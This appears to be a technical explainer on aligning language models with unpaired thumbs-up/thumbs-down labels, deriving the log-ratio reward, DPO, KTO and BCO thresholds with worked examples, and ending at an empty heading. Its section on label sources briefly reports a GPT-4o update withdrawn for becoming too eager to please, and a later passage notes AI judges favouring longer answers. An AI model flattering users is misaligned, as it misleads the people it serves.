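# Training language models on good-or-bad labels as a classification problem

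## Good-or-bad labels and the score they train

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. It first learns those probabilities by imitating a huge body of text, which includes falsehoods, insults and broken code. Developers then train the model further to make the responses people want more probable and the ones they don't want less probable. This step, usually called alignment, typically uses comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Another group of methods needs only single responses, each labeled good or bad, and trains the language model as though it were a classifier that must tell the good ones from the bad.

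Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short email turning down a wedding invitation, likes the result and presses thumbs-up. Another user asks for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list without changing the order. The function scrambles the order, so the user presses thumbs-down. Each click is a binary label, which marks one response to one prompt as good (desirable) or bad (undesirable). The data are unpaired because neither response is compared with another response to the same prompt. For a paired preference, an annotator would have to read two drafts of the wedding email and record which one was better.

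A preference compares two responses to the same prompt, so the difficulty of the task doesn't affect the comparison, but both responses may be poor. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, point out that when annotators rank a model's outputs, there may be no desired response among them. A thumbs-up means that a user was satisfied, but it also depends on how hard the request was and how strict the user is, and it doesn't show whether a better response was possible.

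### Where the labels come from

Users are the obvious source of good-or-bad labels. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. OpenAI withdrew the update days later because the model had become too eager to please.

Most users never press a feedback button. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot, which about 0.1% of the model's messages receive. They chose it partly because it correlated with users returning. When the share of Love reactions on a new user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.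 Their training set of one million examples labeled messages with a heart 1 and all others 0, and they oversampled the hearts to make up a tenth of the data. A 0 mostly means that nobody reacted, which is much weaker evidence of a bad response than a thumbs-down.

Graded scores can be turned into binary labels with a cut-off. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored model responses, and treats a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. A response that scores 4 therefore gets the same label as a useless one.

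Software can also assign the labels. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored sentences with a classifier for toxic comments and with a detector of personal data such as email addresses and card numbers. For lines of Python code, they used a tool that counts violations of PEP8, the language's style guide. Such checks cost almost nothing per example, but any mistakes the checker makes carry over into the labels.

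Researchers often make binary labels out of preference data because most public feedback datasets consist of pairs. In *KTO*, the paper that introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) split *n* pairs into 2*n* single examples, labeling every preferred response desirable and every rejected one undesirable. They describe this as a naive assumption, made for simplicity. In some experiments they kept only one response per prompt, so the data no longer contained any pairs.

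### The log-ratio as a classifier's score

A classifier needs a number for each example, high for one class and low for the other. Here the number comes from two language models. The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses *y* to a prompt *x*. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen model, usually the checkpoint from which training started. The log-ratio compares the two on the same response:

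$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Multiplying it by a positive constant, beta ($\beta$), gives the implied reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\times\text{log-ratio}.$$

Computing the implied reward takes one pass of the response through each model. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the policy's sum for the wedding email is −42 and the reference model's is −45, in natural logarithms. The log-ratio is the difference, 3, so the policy makes this email about 20 times as probable as the reference model does ($e^3\approx 20$). With beta at 0.1, the implied reward is 0.3. If the policy's sum for the Python function is −61 and the reference model's is −59, the log-ratio is −2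 and the implied reward is −0.2.

The raw log-probabilities would make a poor score because each additional token lowers the total, regardless of the response's quality. The function's −61 is lower than the email's −42 largely because the function has more tokens. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability leaves only what training has changed. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every response initially has an implied reward of zero.

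The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability:

$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid maps zero to one half, large positive numbers to nearly 1 and large negative numbers to nearly 0. Its output is the classifier's probability that a response is good, which is 0.57 for the email and 0.45 for the function. Both predictions are narrowly correct, since the email is labeled good and the function bad. Training raises the first number and lowers the second, and it can do so only by changing the policy's probabilities, because the classifier has no other parameters. Learning to classify the responses is therefore the same process as learning to write better ones.

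Beta sets the exchange rate. For the classifier to be 90% sure that a response is good, the implied reward must reach about 2.2. At a beta of 0.5, the policy gets there by making the response 81 times as probable as the reference model does. At 0.1 it takes a factor of roughly 3.5 billion, which is less absurd than it sounds for a text of several hundred tokens, since small changes multiply. A small beta thus lets the policy move far from the reference model and a large one keeps it close. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest 0.1 as a default and up to 0.5 when the reference model is already very good. (They keep the word "reward" for the bare log-ratio and multiply by beta afterwards. The number that enters the sigmoid is the same.)

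### Why the log-ratio counts as a reward

So far the log-ratio is just a convenient score. The reason for calling it a reward comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of using preferences. In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model $r(x,y)$ to human comparisons, then train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

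The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It equals the average log-ratio over responses that the policy produces. The penalty stops the policy from producing unusual text on which the reward model is unreliable, or from repeating a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took over from earlier work:

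$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales the result. $Z(x)$ is the normalising constant, also called the partition function: the prompt-specific factor that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see that this policy is optimal, solve the first equation for the reward,

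$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

and put it back into the objective. For any one prompt, the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at its best, zero, only when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

In the rearranged equation, the reward of a response is the implied reward of the best policy plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write, so even a rough estimate of it takes a lot of computation.

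### In a pair the constant cancels

With paired preferences, nobody needs to know $Z(x)$. The usual model of how people choose between two responses is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference in reward:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. Both answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What is left is a difference of two implied rewards. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on that difference with the logistic loss, which is minus the log of the probability given to the correct label:

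$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

If a rejected draft of the wedding email has an implied reward of −0.2 and the accepted draft has 0.3, the difference is 0.5. The model then gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.62, and the loss is 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, and it is larger for pairs that the implied reward puts in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

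DPO therefore removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It also loses nothing by ignoring the constant. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions lead to the same preferences and the same best policy if the difference between them depends only on the prompt.

### For a single response it stays

Now take the thumbs-up on its own. The simplest model of such a label is that a response with reward *r* earns a thumbs-up with probability $\sigma(r)$. Substituting the expression for the reward gives

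$$p(\text{good}\mid x,y)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)\right),$$

with no second response to subtract. The equivalence that protects DPO fails here as well. Add 2 to the reward of every response to one prompt, and all preferences between those responses stay as they were, but each response becomes more likely to get a thumbs-up.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose good responses have a reward of 1, bad ones have a reward of 0, and beta is 0.5. On an easy prompt, everything the reference model writes is good, so the best policy equals the reference model and every response has an implied reward of 0. On a hard prompt, where only 1% of the reference model's output is good, $Z(x)$ is about 1.06 and a good response has an implied reward of 0.97, although the true reward of a good response is 1 on both prompts. A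 bad response to the hard prompt has an implied reward of −0.03, almost the same as a good response to the easy one. Within the hard prompt, the gap between good and bad responses is still exactly 1, which is what a method that compares pairs would need.

A classifier for single responses needs a substitute for the missing constant. Ethayarajh and colleagues and Jung and colleagues both subtract a threshold from the implied reward, though they compute it differently. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids the problem by changing the reward from a response's score to its quantile, which is its rank among the reference model's own responses on a scale from 0 to 1. If there are no ties, quantiles are spread evenly over that scale, so the constant is $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ for every prompt. This method needs graded scores, because nearly all responses tie under good-or-bad labels.

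### History

Training on bad examples predates the log-ratio. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. In their tests, when a model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They added a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$ to ordinary training, where *p* is the model's probability for an unwanted token, such as one that had already appeared. The penalty has to be applied token by token because the probability of a whole response is so close to zero that $\log(1-p)$ hardly changes whatever the model does. By contrast, halving the probability changes a log-ratio by the same amount, however small the probability is.

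Adolphs and colleagues moved on to whole responses with positive or negative labels, like the ones users gave Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They trained their model to imitate the positive responses. For each token in a negative response, the loss trained the model to prefer an alternative drawn from its own top predictions.

Korbak and colleagues kept the bad text in the pretraining data and labelled it. They put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, depending on whether its score reached a threshold. When generating text, they started from the "good" marker. In models with 124 million parameters, this cut the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

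None of these losses compared the policy with a reference model. DPO added that comparison in May 2023, at first only for pairs of responses. Point-wise variants for single responses with binary or continuous labels appeared by the end of that year. KTO and BCO (Binary Classifier Optimization, from Jung and colleagues) followed in 2024. KTO applies a weighted sigmoid loss, which levels off for badly misclassified examples, while BCO keeps the logistic loss and adds a moving threshold and weights for the prompts.

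## The logistic loss and its threshold

A classifier also needs a loss, a number that is high when its predictions are wrong. The logistic loss that DPO applies to pairs also works for a single response, with the implied reward minus a threshold, written delta ($\delta$), as the score:

$$\ell_{\text{good}}=-\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta-\delta),\qquad \ell_{\text{bad}}=-\log\sigma(\delta-\hat r_\theta).$$

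A response whose implied reward equals the threshold has a probability of one half of being good, and its loss is 0.69 under either label. Correct predictions have a lower loss, which falls towards zero as the reward moves away from the threshold. For wrong predictions, the loss grows almost linearly with the distance from the threshold, so a bad response with a reward 10 above it has a loss of about 10. With the threshold at zero, the loss is 0.55 for the wedding email (implied reward 0.3, labeled good) and 0.60 for the Python function (−0.2, labeled bad).

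The threshold replaces the missing normalising constant. Under the earlier model of a thumbs-up, the correct threshold for a prompt is $-\beta\log Z(x)$, which is −1 for the easy prompt in the earlier calculation and −0.03 for the hard one. BCO and KTO instead use one threshold for many prompts.

Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models*, make the same substitution when they label their data, which are generated images with scores. In theory, training should make an image more probable than it was under the reference model only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$. They replace that quantity with a single cut-off on the scores, typically the median, and label every image at or above it good. Their logistic loss then has no threshold. A thumbs-up comes without a score, so a method trained on thumbs-up labels has to put the threshold in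 the classifier.

### What one update does

Let $p=\sigma(\hat r_\theta-\delta)$ be the classifier's probability that a response is good. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(s)$ with respect to *s* is $\sigma(s)-1$, and the derivative of $-\log\sigma(-s)$ is $\sigma(s)$. The reference model is frozen and the threshold counts as a constant during the update, so the parameters affect the score only through $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The chain rule then gives

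$$\nabla_\theta\ell_{\text{good}}=-(1-p)\,\beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad \nabla_\theta\ell_{\text{bad}}=p\,\beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient. Ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example responses, follows $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ without scaling it. The logistic loss takes the same step for a good response and the reverse step for a bad one, but scales both by beta and by the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. With beta at 0.1, the scaling factor is 0.043 for the wedding email and 0.045 for the function. If the email's reward were 3 above the threshold, the wrong label would have a probability of only 0.05, and the update would barely change the email's probability. If the reward were 3 below the threshold, the wrong label would have a probability of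 0.95.

The reverse step lowers the probability of the scrambled function. Because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, the total probability of the other responses must rise by the same amount, but the thumbs-down contains no information about which of them should become more likely.

The threshold affects an update only through *p*. Raising the threshold gives every good response more weight and every bad response less, so it sets the balance between imitating good responses and suppressing bad ones. DPO has no such balance to set, because it gives both responses in a pair the same weight, $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$.

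### An upper bound on the DPO loss

Jung and colleagues prove that, for a good and a bad response to the same prompt, the sum of the two responses' individual logistic losses is always greater than the DPO loss of the pair.

The proof takes a few lines. Write *a* for the implied reward of the good response and *b* for that of the bad one. Since $-\log\sigma(s)=\log(1+e^{-s})$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{b-a})$. The two logistic losses add up to

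$$\log(1+e^{\delta-a})+\log(1+e^{b-\delta})=\log\big(1+e^{b-a}+e^{\delta-a}+e^{b-\delta}\big).$$

The bracket on the right contains every term in the DPO loss plus two more exponentials, $e^{\delta-a}+e^{b-\delta}$. Exponentials are positive, so the sum is larger for any threshold.

| Good reward | Bad reward | Threshold | DPO loss | Logistic loss (sum) | Extra exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
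| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.627 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.127 | 3.055 | 20.09 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.127 | 0.627 | 0.74 |

Rewards of 5 for a good response and 3 for a bad one are as far apart as rewards of 1 and −1, so the DPO loss is the same. With the threshold at zero, however, the classifier assigns the bad response a 95% probability of being good, and almost all of the logistic loss comes from that mistake. Moving the threshold to 4 puts the two responses on opposite sides of it again.

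The average logistic loss over a dataset of pairs splits into an average over the good responses and an average over the bad ones. Shuffling the bad responses among the pairs changes neither average, so training doesn't require a record of which good response was paired with which bad one.

The argument requires both classes to come from the same prompts. If the thumbs-up came from requests for emails and the thumbs-down from requests for code, the inequality would still hold, but its smaller side would compare responses to different prompts. Their normalising constants don't cancel, so that side would no longer be a DPO loss. BCO's prompt weights are meant for such data.

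### How much the bound explains

Later papers have used the bound to justify training on single labels. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), for example, credits it with making alignment possible without explicit pairs. The bound does give one guarantee: if training drives the logistic loss close to zero, the DPO loss must also be close to zero.

For most of training, the bound does not guarantee that the DPO loss has fallen. The DPO loss starts at 0.693 and the logistic loss at 1.386, so the bound guarantees a decrease only once the logistic loss has more than halved. If the two rewards are equally far from the threshold on opposite sides, this happens when they are 1.76 apart, and the actual DPO loss is by then already 0.16.

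Upper bounds on the DPO loss are also easy to construct, and minimising one need not minimise the loss itself, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations. For example, adding the average length of the policy's responses to the DPO loss gives an upper bound, but minimising it would mostly teach the model to be brief.

A more convincing explanation comes from splitting the logistic loss into two parts:

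$$-\log\sigma(s)=h(s)-\frac{s}{2},\qquad h(s)=\log\!\big(e^{s/2}+e^{-s/2}\big).$$

The function *h* has the same value for *s* and −*s*. It is lowest at zero and rises in both directions. Applied to the two losses, the split gives

$$\text{DPO: } h(a-b)-\frac{a-b}{2},\qquad \text{logistic: } h(a-\delta)+h(b-\delta)-\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

Swapping the labels of the two responses changes only the last term, which is identical in both losses, so the labels push the rewards apart equally strongly in both. DPO penalizes the gap between the rewards, while the logistic loss penalizes each reward's distance from the threshold. All rewards are zero when training starts, so if the threshold is also zero, *h* is flat at that point in both losses. The first update on the same pairs is therefore identical for DPO and the logistic loss, and they diverge only as the rewards grow.

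Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, prove the DPO half of this for a distribution of responses to one prompt. Averaged over all pairs, the part of the DPO loss that depends on preferences reduces to a sum over single responses. In that sum, each response's log-probability is multiplied by a score, the response's chance of being preferred to a random alternative minus one half. In this view, pairs aren't essential to DPO, and a good-or-bad label, coded as +½ or −½, can serve as a noisy estimate of the score.

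A thumbs-up isn't quite such a reading, though, because the scores must average zero within a prompt, and on an easy prompt every response may earn a thumbs-up. Guo and colleagues therefore subtract the prompt's average label from each label. If a prompt has only one labeled response, a form of the missing-constant problem returns, because the average is the label itself and subtracting it leaves zero. The baseline then has to come from other prompts.

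The different restraints matter most when the level of the rewards varies between prompts. Suppose one prompt has rewards of 5 (good) and 3 (bad), and another has −3 (good) and −5 (bad). DPO's loss is 0.127 on each, the same as if both prompts had rewards of 1 and −1. With a threshold of zero, midway between the average good reward of 1 and the average bad reward of −1, the logistic loss is 3.055 on each prompt. This loss is high because the bad response to the first prompt has a reward 6 higher than the good response to the second. No single threshold can separate the classes, although a separate threshold for each prompt could.

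This extra restraint can also be useful. DPO's loss stays the same if the log-probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount, and Guo and colleagues note that the two often do fall together in practice. The policy then shifts probability to text outside the training data. A logistic loss with a fixed threshold penalises a good response whose reward falls too low, whatever happens to the bad one. Part of that protection disappears if the threshold follows the average reward, because lowering every reward in the dataset by 2 would eventually lower the threshold by 2 as well and leave the loss unchanged.

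### BCO's midpoint

Jung and colleagues choose the threshold that makes their bound as tight as possible. For one pair, that means minimising the extra exponentials, $e^{\delta-a}+e^{b-\delta}$. Their product is $e^{b-a}$, which doesn't depend on the threshold. When two positive numbers have a fixed product, their sum is smallest when they are equal (the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means). Setting $\delta-a=b-\delta$ gives

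$$\delta=\frac{a+b}{2},$$

the midpoint between the two rewards. For rewards of 5 and 3 this is 4, the value in the last row of the table.

Unpaired data have no individual midpoints, so BCO uses the midpoint between the average reward of the good responses and the average reward of the bad ones:

$$\delta=\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\hat r_\theta]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\hat r_\theta]\Big).$$

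The rewards change with every update, and a batch of a few dozen responses gives only a noisy estimate of the two averages. BCO therefore keeps an exponential moving average, which at each step mixes the old threshold with the new estimate:

$$\delta_t=m\,\delta_{t-1}+(1-m)\,\hat\delta_t.$$

A value of *m* close to 1 removes more noise but makes the threshold follow the rewards more slowly. If *m* is 0.9 and the midpoint falls by 0.01 at every step, the threshold settles about 0.09 above the midpoint, or nine steps behind it. The error disappears once the rewards stop drifting.

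There is a second, more lasting source of bias. The midpoint of the averages is not generally the threshold that makes the bound tightest over a whole dataset. Minimising the average of the extra exponentials gives

$$\delta^*=\tfrac12\Big(\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[e^{\hat r_\theta}\big]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[e^{-\hat r_\theta}\big]\Big),$$

which equals BCO's midpoint if all good responses have one reward and all bad responses another. Otherwise the two can be far apart, particularly because a log-ratio has no lower limit: training can make a bad response a billion times less probable, and then a billion times less probable again. Suppose every good response has a reward of 1, nine of ten bad responses have −1, and the tenth has −40. The single outlier drags the average of the bad rewards down to −4.9 and BCO's threshold to −1.95. The nine ordinary bad responses now lie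 above the threshold, and the classifier gives each a 72% probability of being good. The tightest threshold would be −0.05. It has its own weakness, since it depends heavily on the highest-scoring bad responses and the lowest-scoring good ones, which are the likeliest to be mislabeled.

Software can also define delta differently from the formula, which uses the midpoint of the two class averages. *BCO Trainer*, the documentation for the method in Hugging Face's widely used training library TRL, describes delta as the moving average of all implied rewards. An average over all rewards equals the midpoint only when the two classes are equally large or have the same average.

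### KTO's estimate from mismatched responses

KTO gets its threshold from a different argument. Its starting point is prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes, in which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a response against everything the policy might have written instead. The reference point is then the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses, that is, the KL divergence:

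$$z_0=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

KTO subtracts $z_0$ from the bare log-ratio and multiplies the result by beta, so in the notation used here the threshold is $\beta z_0$.

Computing $z_0$ exactly would require fresh responses from the policy at every step, and generating text is slow. KTO instead reuses the responses in the current batch. It pairs each prompt with the response to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first response. The wedding invitation might end up with the Python function as its answer. Both models compute the probability of each mismatched response, and the average log-ratio, with negative values replaced by zero, becomes the threshold for the whole batch:

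$$\hat z_0=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right),\qquad y_{m+1}=y_1.$$

Here *m* is the number of examples in the batch. Using the log-ratios of the correctly matched responses would avoid the extra computation, since they are already available. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't use them because people often chose those responses as especially good or bad examples, so their rewards are larger in magnitude than those of typical responses.

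This estimate has several biases, as its inventors say. The policy would not answer a wedding invitation with a Python function, so mismatched responses like this are a poor sample of its output. Training may also make bad responses less probable after any prompt, including the wrong one, which lowers the estimate. Clipping at zero raises it, because an average over a few mismatched responses can be negative even though a true KL divergence can't. If one batch gives −0.3 and the next 0.3, the unclipped average is 0, while the clipped values, 0 and 0.3, average 0.15. But clipping also makes the estimate vary less from batch to batch.

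The estimate of the KL divergence depends on the batch a single processor handles at a time. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* recommends at least four examples per step and warns that with fewer, the estimate will be poor even if the total batch is large. TRL also offers a variant of the loss that doesn't estimate it, for data whose good responses are better than what the model would normally write.

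Ethayarajh and colleagues say the threshold helps because, if the policy raises the reward of a good response in a blunt way, the KL divergence rises too and the policy makes no progress. To make progress, they argue, it must learn what specifically makes the response good. But KTO treats $\hat z_0$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the threshold only changes how much weight each example gets, and nothing in the update directly lowers the KL divergence.

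### Opposite signs

BCO's and KTO's thresholds differ in more than the method of estimation. Both start from averages of log-ratios, but over different responses, and that can reverse the sign. Averaged over the policy's responses, the log-ratio is a KL divergence and can't be negative. Averaged over the reference model's responses, it can't be positive:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\text{log-ratio}\big]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\le 0.$$

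For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one good and one bad, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives the good response 0.8 and the bad one 0.2, so the log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92. Their average is −0.22 when weighted by the reference model's probabilities and 0.19 when weighted by the policy's. The first average is also BCO's midpoint here (with beta at 1), and the second is KTO's exact reference point.

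Jung and colleagues argue that KTO's clipping holds training back. If the labeled responses resemble the reference model's output, as they roughly do after fine-tuning on the same dataset, their average reward must fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. Training pushes good responses above the threshold and bad ones below it, so the average reward tends to stay near the threshold. Because clipping stops the threshold from going below zero, it keeps the policy close to the reference model.

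The gradient of the logistic loss shows the same effect. With rewards of 1 and −5 and a threshold of zero, the good response has a weight of 0.27 and the bad one 0.007, so training barely lowers the bad response's reward any further. With the threshold at the midpoint of the two rewards, −2, both responses have a weight of 0.05.

When Jung and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Capybara, a dataset of conversations, KTO's threshold dropped to zero early on and stayed there. Ethayarajh and colleagues had predicted that the estimated threshold would quickly approach zero if developers first fine-tuned a model on the same good responses that they later used for KTO, and took the result as the reference model. In that case, they say, developers can set the threshold to zero and save the computation. Without prior fine-tuning, or if the fine-tuning data are not a subset of the KTO data, developers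 have to estimate it. Jung and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on the preferred responses from each dataset, so they were testing a case in which Ethayarajh and colleagues consider a zero threshold harmless.

### Training with and without the threshold

The most direct test of BCO's threshold compares the full method with the same logistic loss at a threshold of zero. In the 2025 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues ran this comparison on UltraFeedback and Capybara, using two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They split the preference pairs into good and bad responses, so both classes had the same prompts, as the theorem requires. They used three random seeds for each run, and GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with the preferred responses in the test set.

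Although its bound is loose, the loss without a threshold beat ordinary fine-tuning in every case, but it did worse than DPO. Adding the moving threshold raised the win rate notably and brought BCO level with DPO in most settings.

It is less certain why the threshold helps. In a run with Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, the extra exponentials were smaller with the threshold than without it, but the threshold was designed to shrink them. Jung and colleagues also found that models trained with BCO and DPO moved a similar distance from the reference model, while those trained with KTO and the unshifted loss stayed much closer. They conjecture that the tighter bound makes BCO behave more like DPO. But distance from the reference model isn't a benefit in itself, and developers can increase it by lowering beta or raising the learning rate. All methods in this comparison used a beta of 0.1 and a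 learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at ten times that rate for KTO, because its rewards tend to be smaller. A version without BCO's threshold might likewise have matched BCO with other settings.

Length is another possible explanation. The methods with higher win rates also wrote longer responses:

| Model and dataset | Logistic loss, threshold 0 | KTO | DPO | BCO |
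|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback | 283 | 298 | 326 | 333 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Capybara | 324 | 323 | 387 | 417 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, UltraFeedback | 310 | 317 | 325 | 337 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Capybara | 331 | 345 | 375 | 398 |

*Average length of the generated responses in tokens, from Jung and colleagues.*

On Capybara, the threshold made Llama's responses 29% longer. The instructions for GPT-4o told it to ignore length, but AI judges often favor longer answers anyway. Jung and colleagues also tested BCO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that corrects for length. Those results don't include the loss without a threshold, so they can't show how much of the threshold's benefit would remain after the correction.

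The KTO paper tested its threshold on different abilities. It trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a model based on Mistral-7B, for one pass through UltraFeedback, once with the estimated threshold and once with the threshold fixed at zero. The model had earlier been fine-tuned on a different dataset, UltraChat, so by the paper's rule the threshold needed to be estimated.

| Test | With threshold | Without |
|---|---|---|
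| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 52.6 | 49.0 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 31.2 | 29.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate in open-ended chat) | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.6 | 58.5 |

*Scores in percent, from Ethayarajh and colleagues.*

Removing the threshold lowered KTO's score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH, but by less than half a point on chat, programming and general knowledge. Ethayarajh and colleagues give no error margins for these scores, so the smallest differences may be noise. Even without the threshold, KTO scored well above DPO's 40.0 on GSM8K and 44.1 on BBH, so most of its lead on these two tests must come from something else.

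## What distribution the classifier fits

Each loss has a target policy, which it would produce with unlimited labels and perfect optimization. More data moves the trained model closer to that target. Methods that train on good-or-bad labels can have different targets, depending on their loss and how they handle the missing normalizing constant.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference model writes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Users give A a thumbs-up 90% of the time, B 50% and C 10%. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that response $y$ to prompt $x$ gets a thumbs-up, and assume that the reference model wrote all the labeled responses.

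### The classifier learns log-odds

Start with a classifier that can give each response any score *s*, with no language model behind it. Its average logistic loss on a response is

$$-q\log\sigma(s)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-s).$$

The derivative with respect to *s* is $\sigma(s)-q$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(s)=q$. The best score is therefore the log-odds of a good label, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 2.20 for A, 0 for B and −2.20 for C. This score doesn't depend on how often the response occurs in the data, as long as it occurs at least once.

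When a policy supplies the score, $\hat r_\theta-\delta$ has to equal the log-odds. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{q(y\mid x)}{1-q(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

This is the best policy from reinforcement learning with the log-odds as the reward. Its probabilities sum to one only if

$$\delta(x)=-\beta\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{q(y\mid x)}{1-q(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

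With beta at 1, multiplying the reference probabilities by the odds of 9, 1 and 1/9 gives 4.5, 0.3 and 0.022, which add up to 4.82. Dividing by that sum gives a policy of 0.933, 0.062 and 0.005, and the threshold is $-\log 4.82=-1.57$. With beta at 0.1, the odds are raised to the tenth power, and the policy would produce anything other than A about twice in ten billion attempts.

On a harder prompt, the odds of a thumbs-up might be nine times lower for every response, making the chances 50%, 10% and 1.2%. The ratios between the responses' odds stay the same, so the target policy is still 0.933, 0.062 and 0.005, but the threshold has to rise by $\log 9$, to 0.62.

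If both prompts share a threshold of zero, no policy can produce the right scores for either, because the probabilities would have to add up to 4.82 on the easy prompt and 0.54 on the hard one. Minimising the logistic loss over policies whose probabilities sum to one gives 0.793, 0.189 and 0.018 on the easy prompt and 0.960, 0.037 and 0.003 on the hard one. The policy ends up too close to the reference model on the first prompt and too far from it on the second, and more data would not correct this. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, similarly object that KTO treats the normalising constant as the same for every prompt in a batch.

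### Other targets for the same labels

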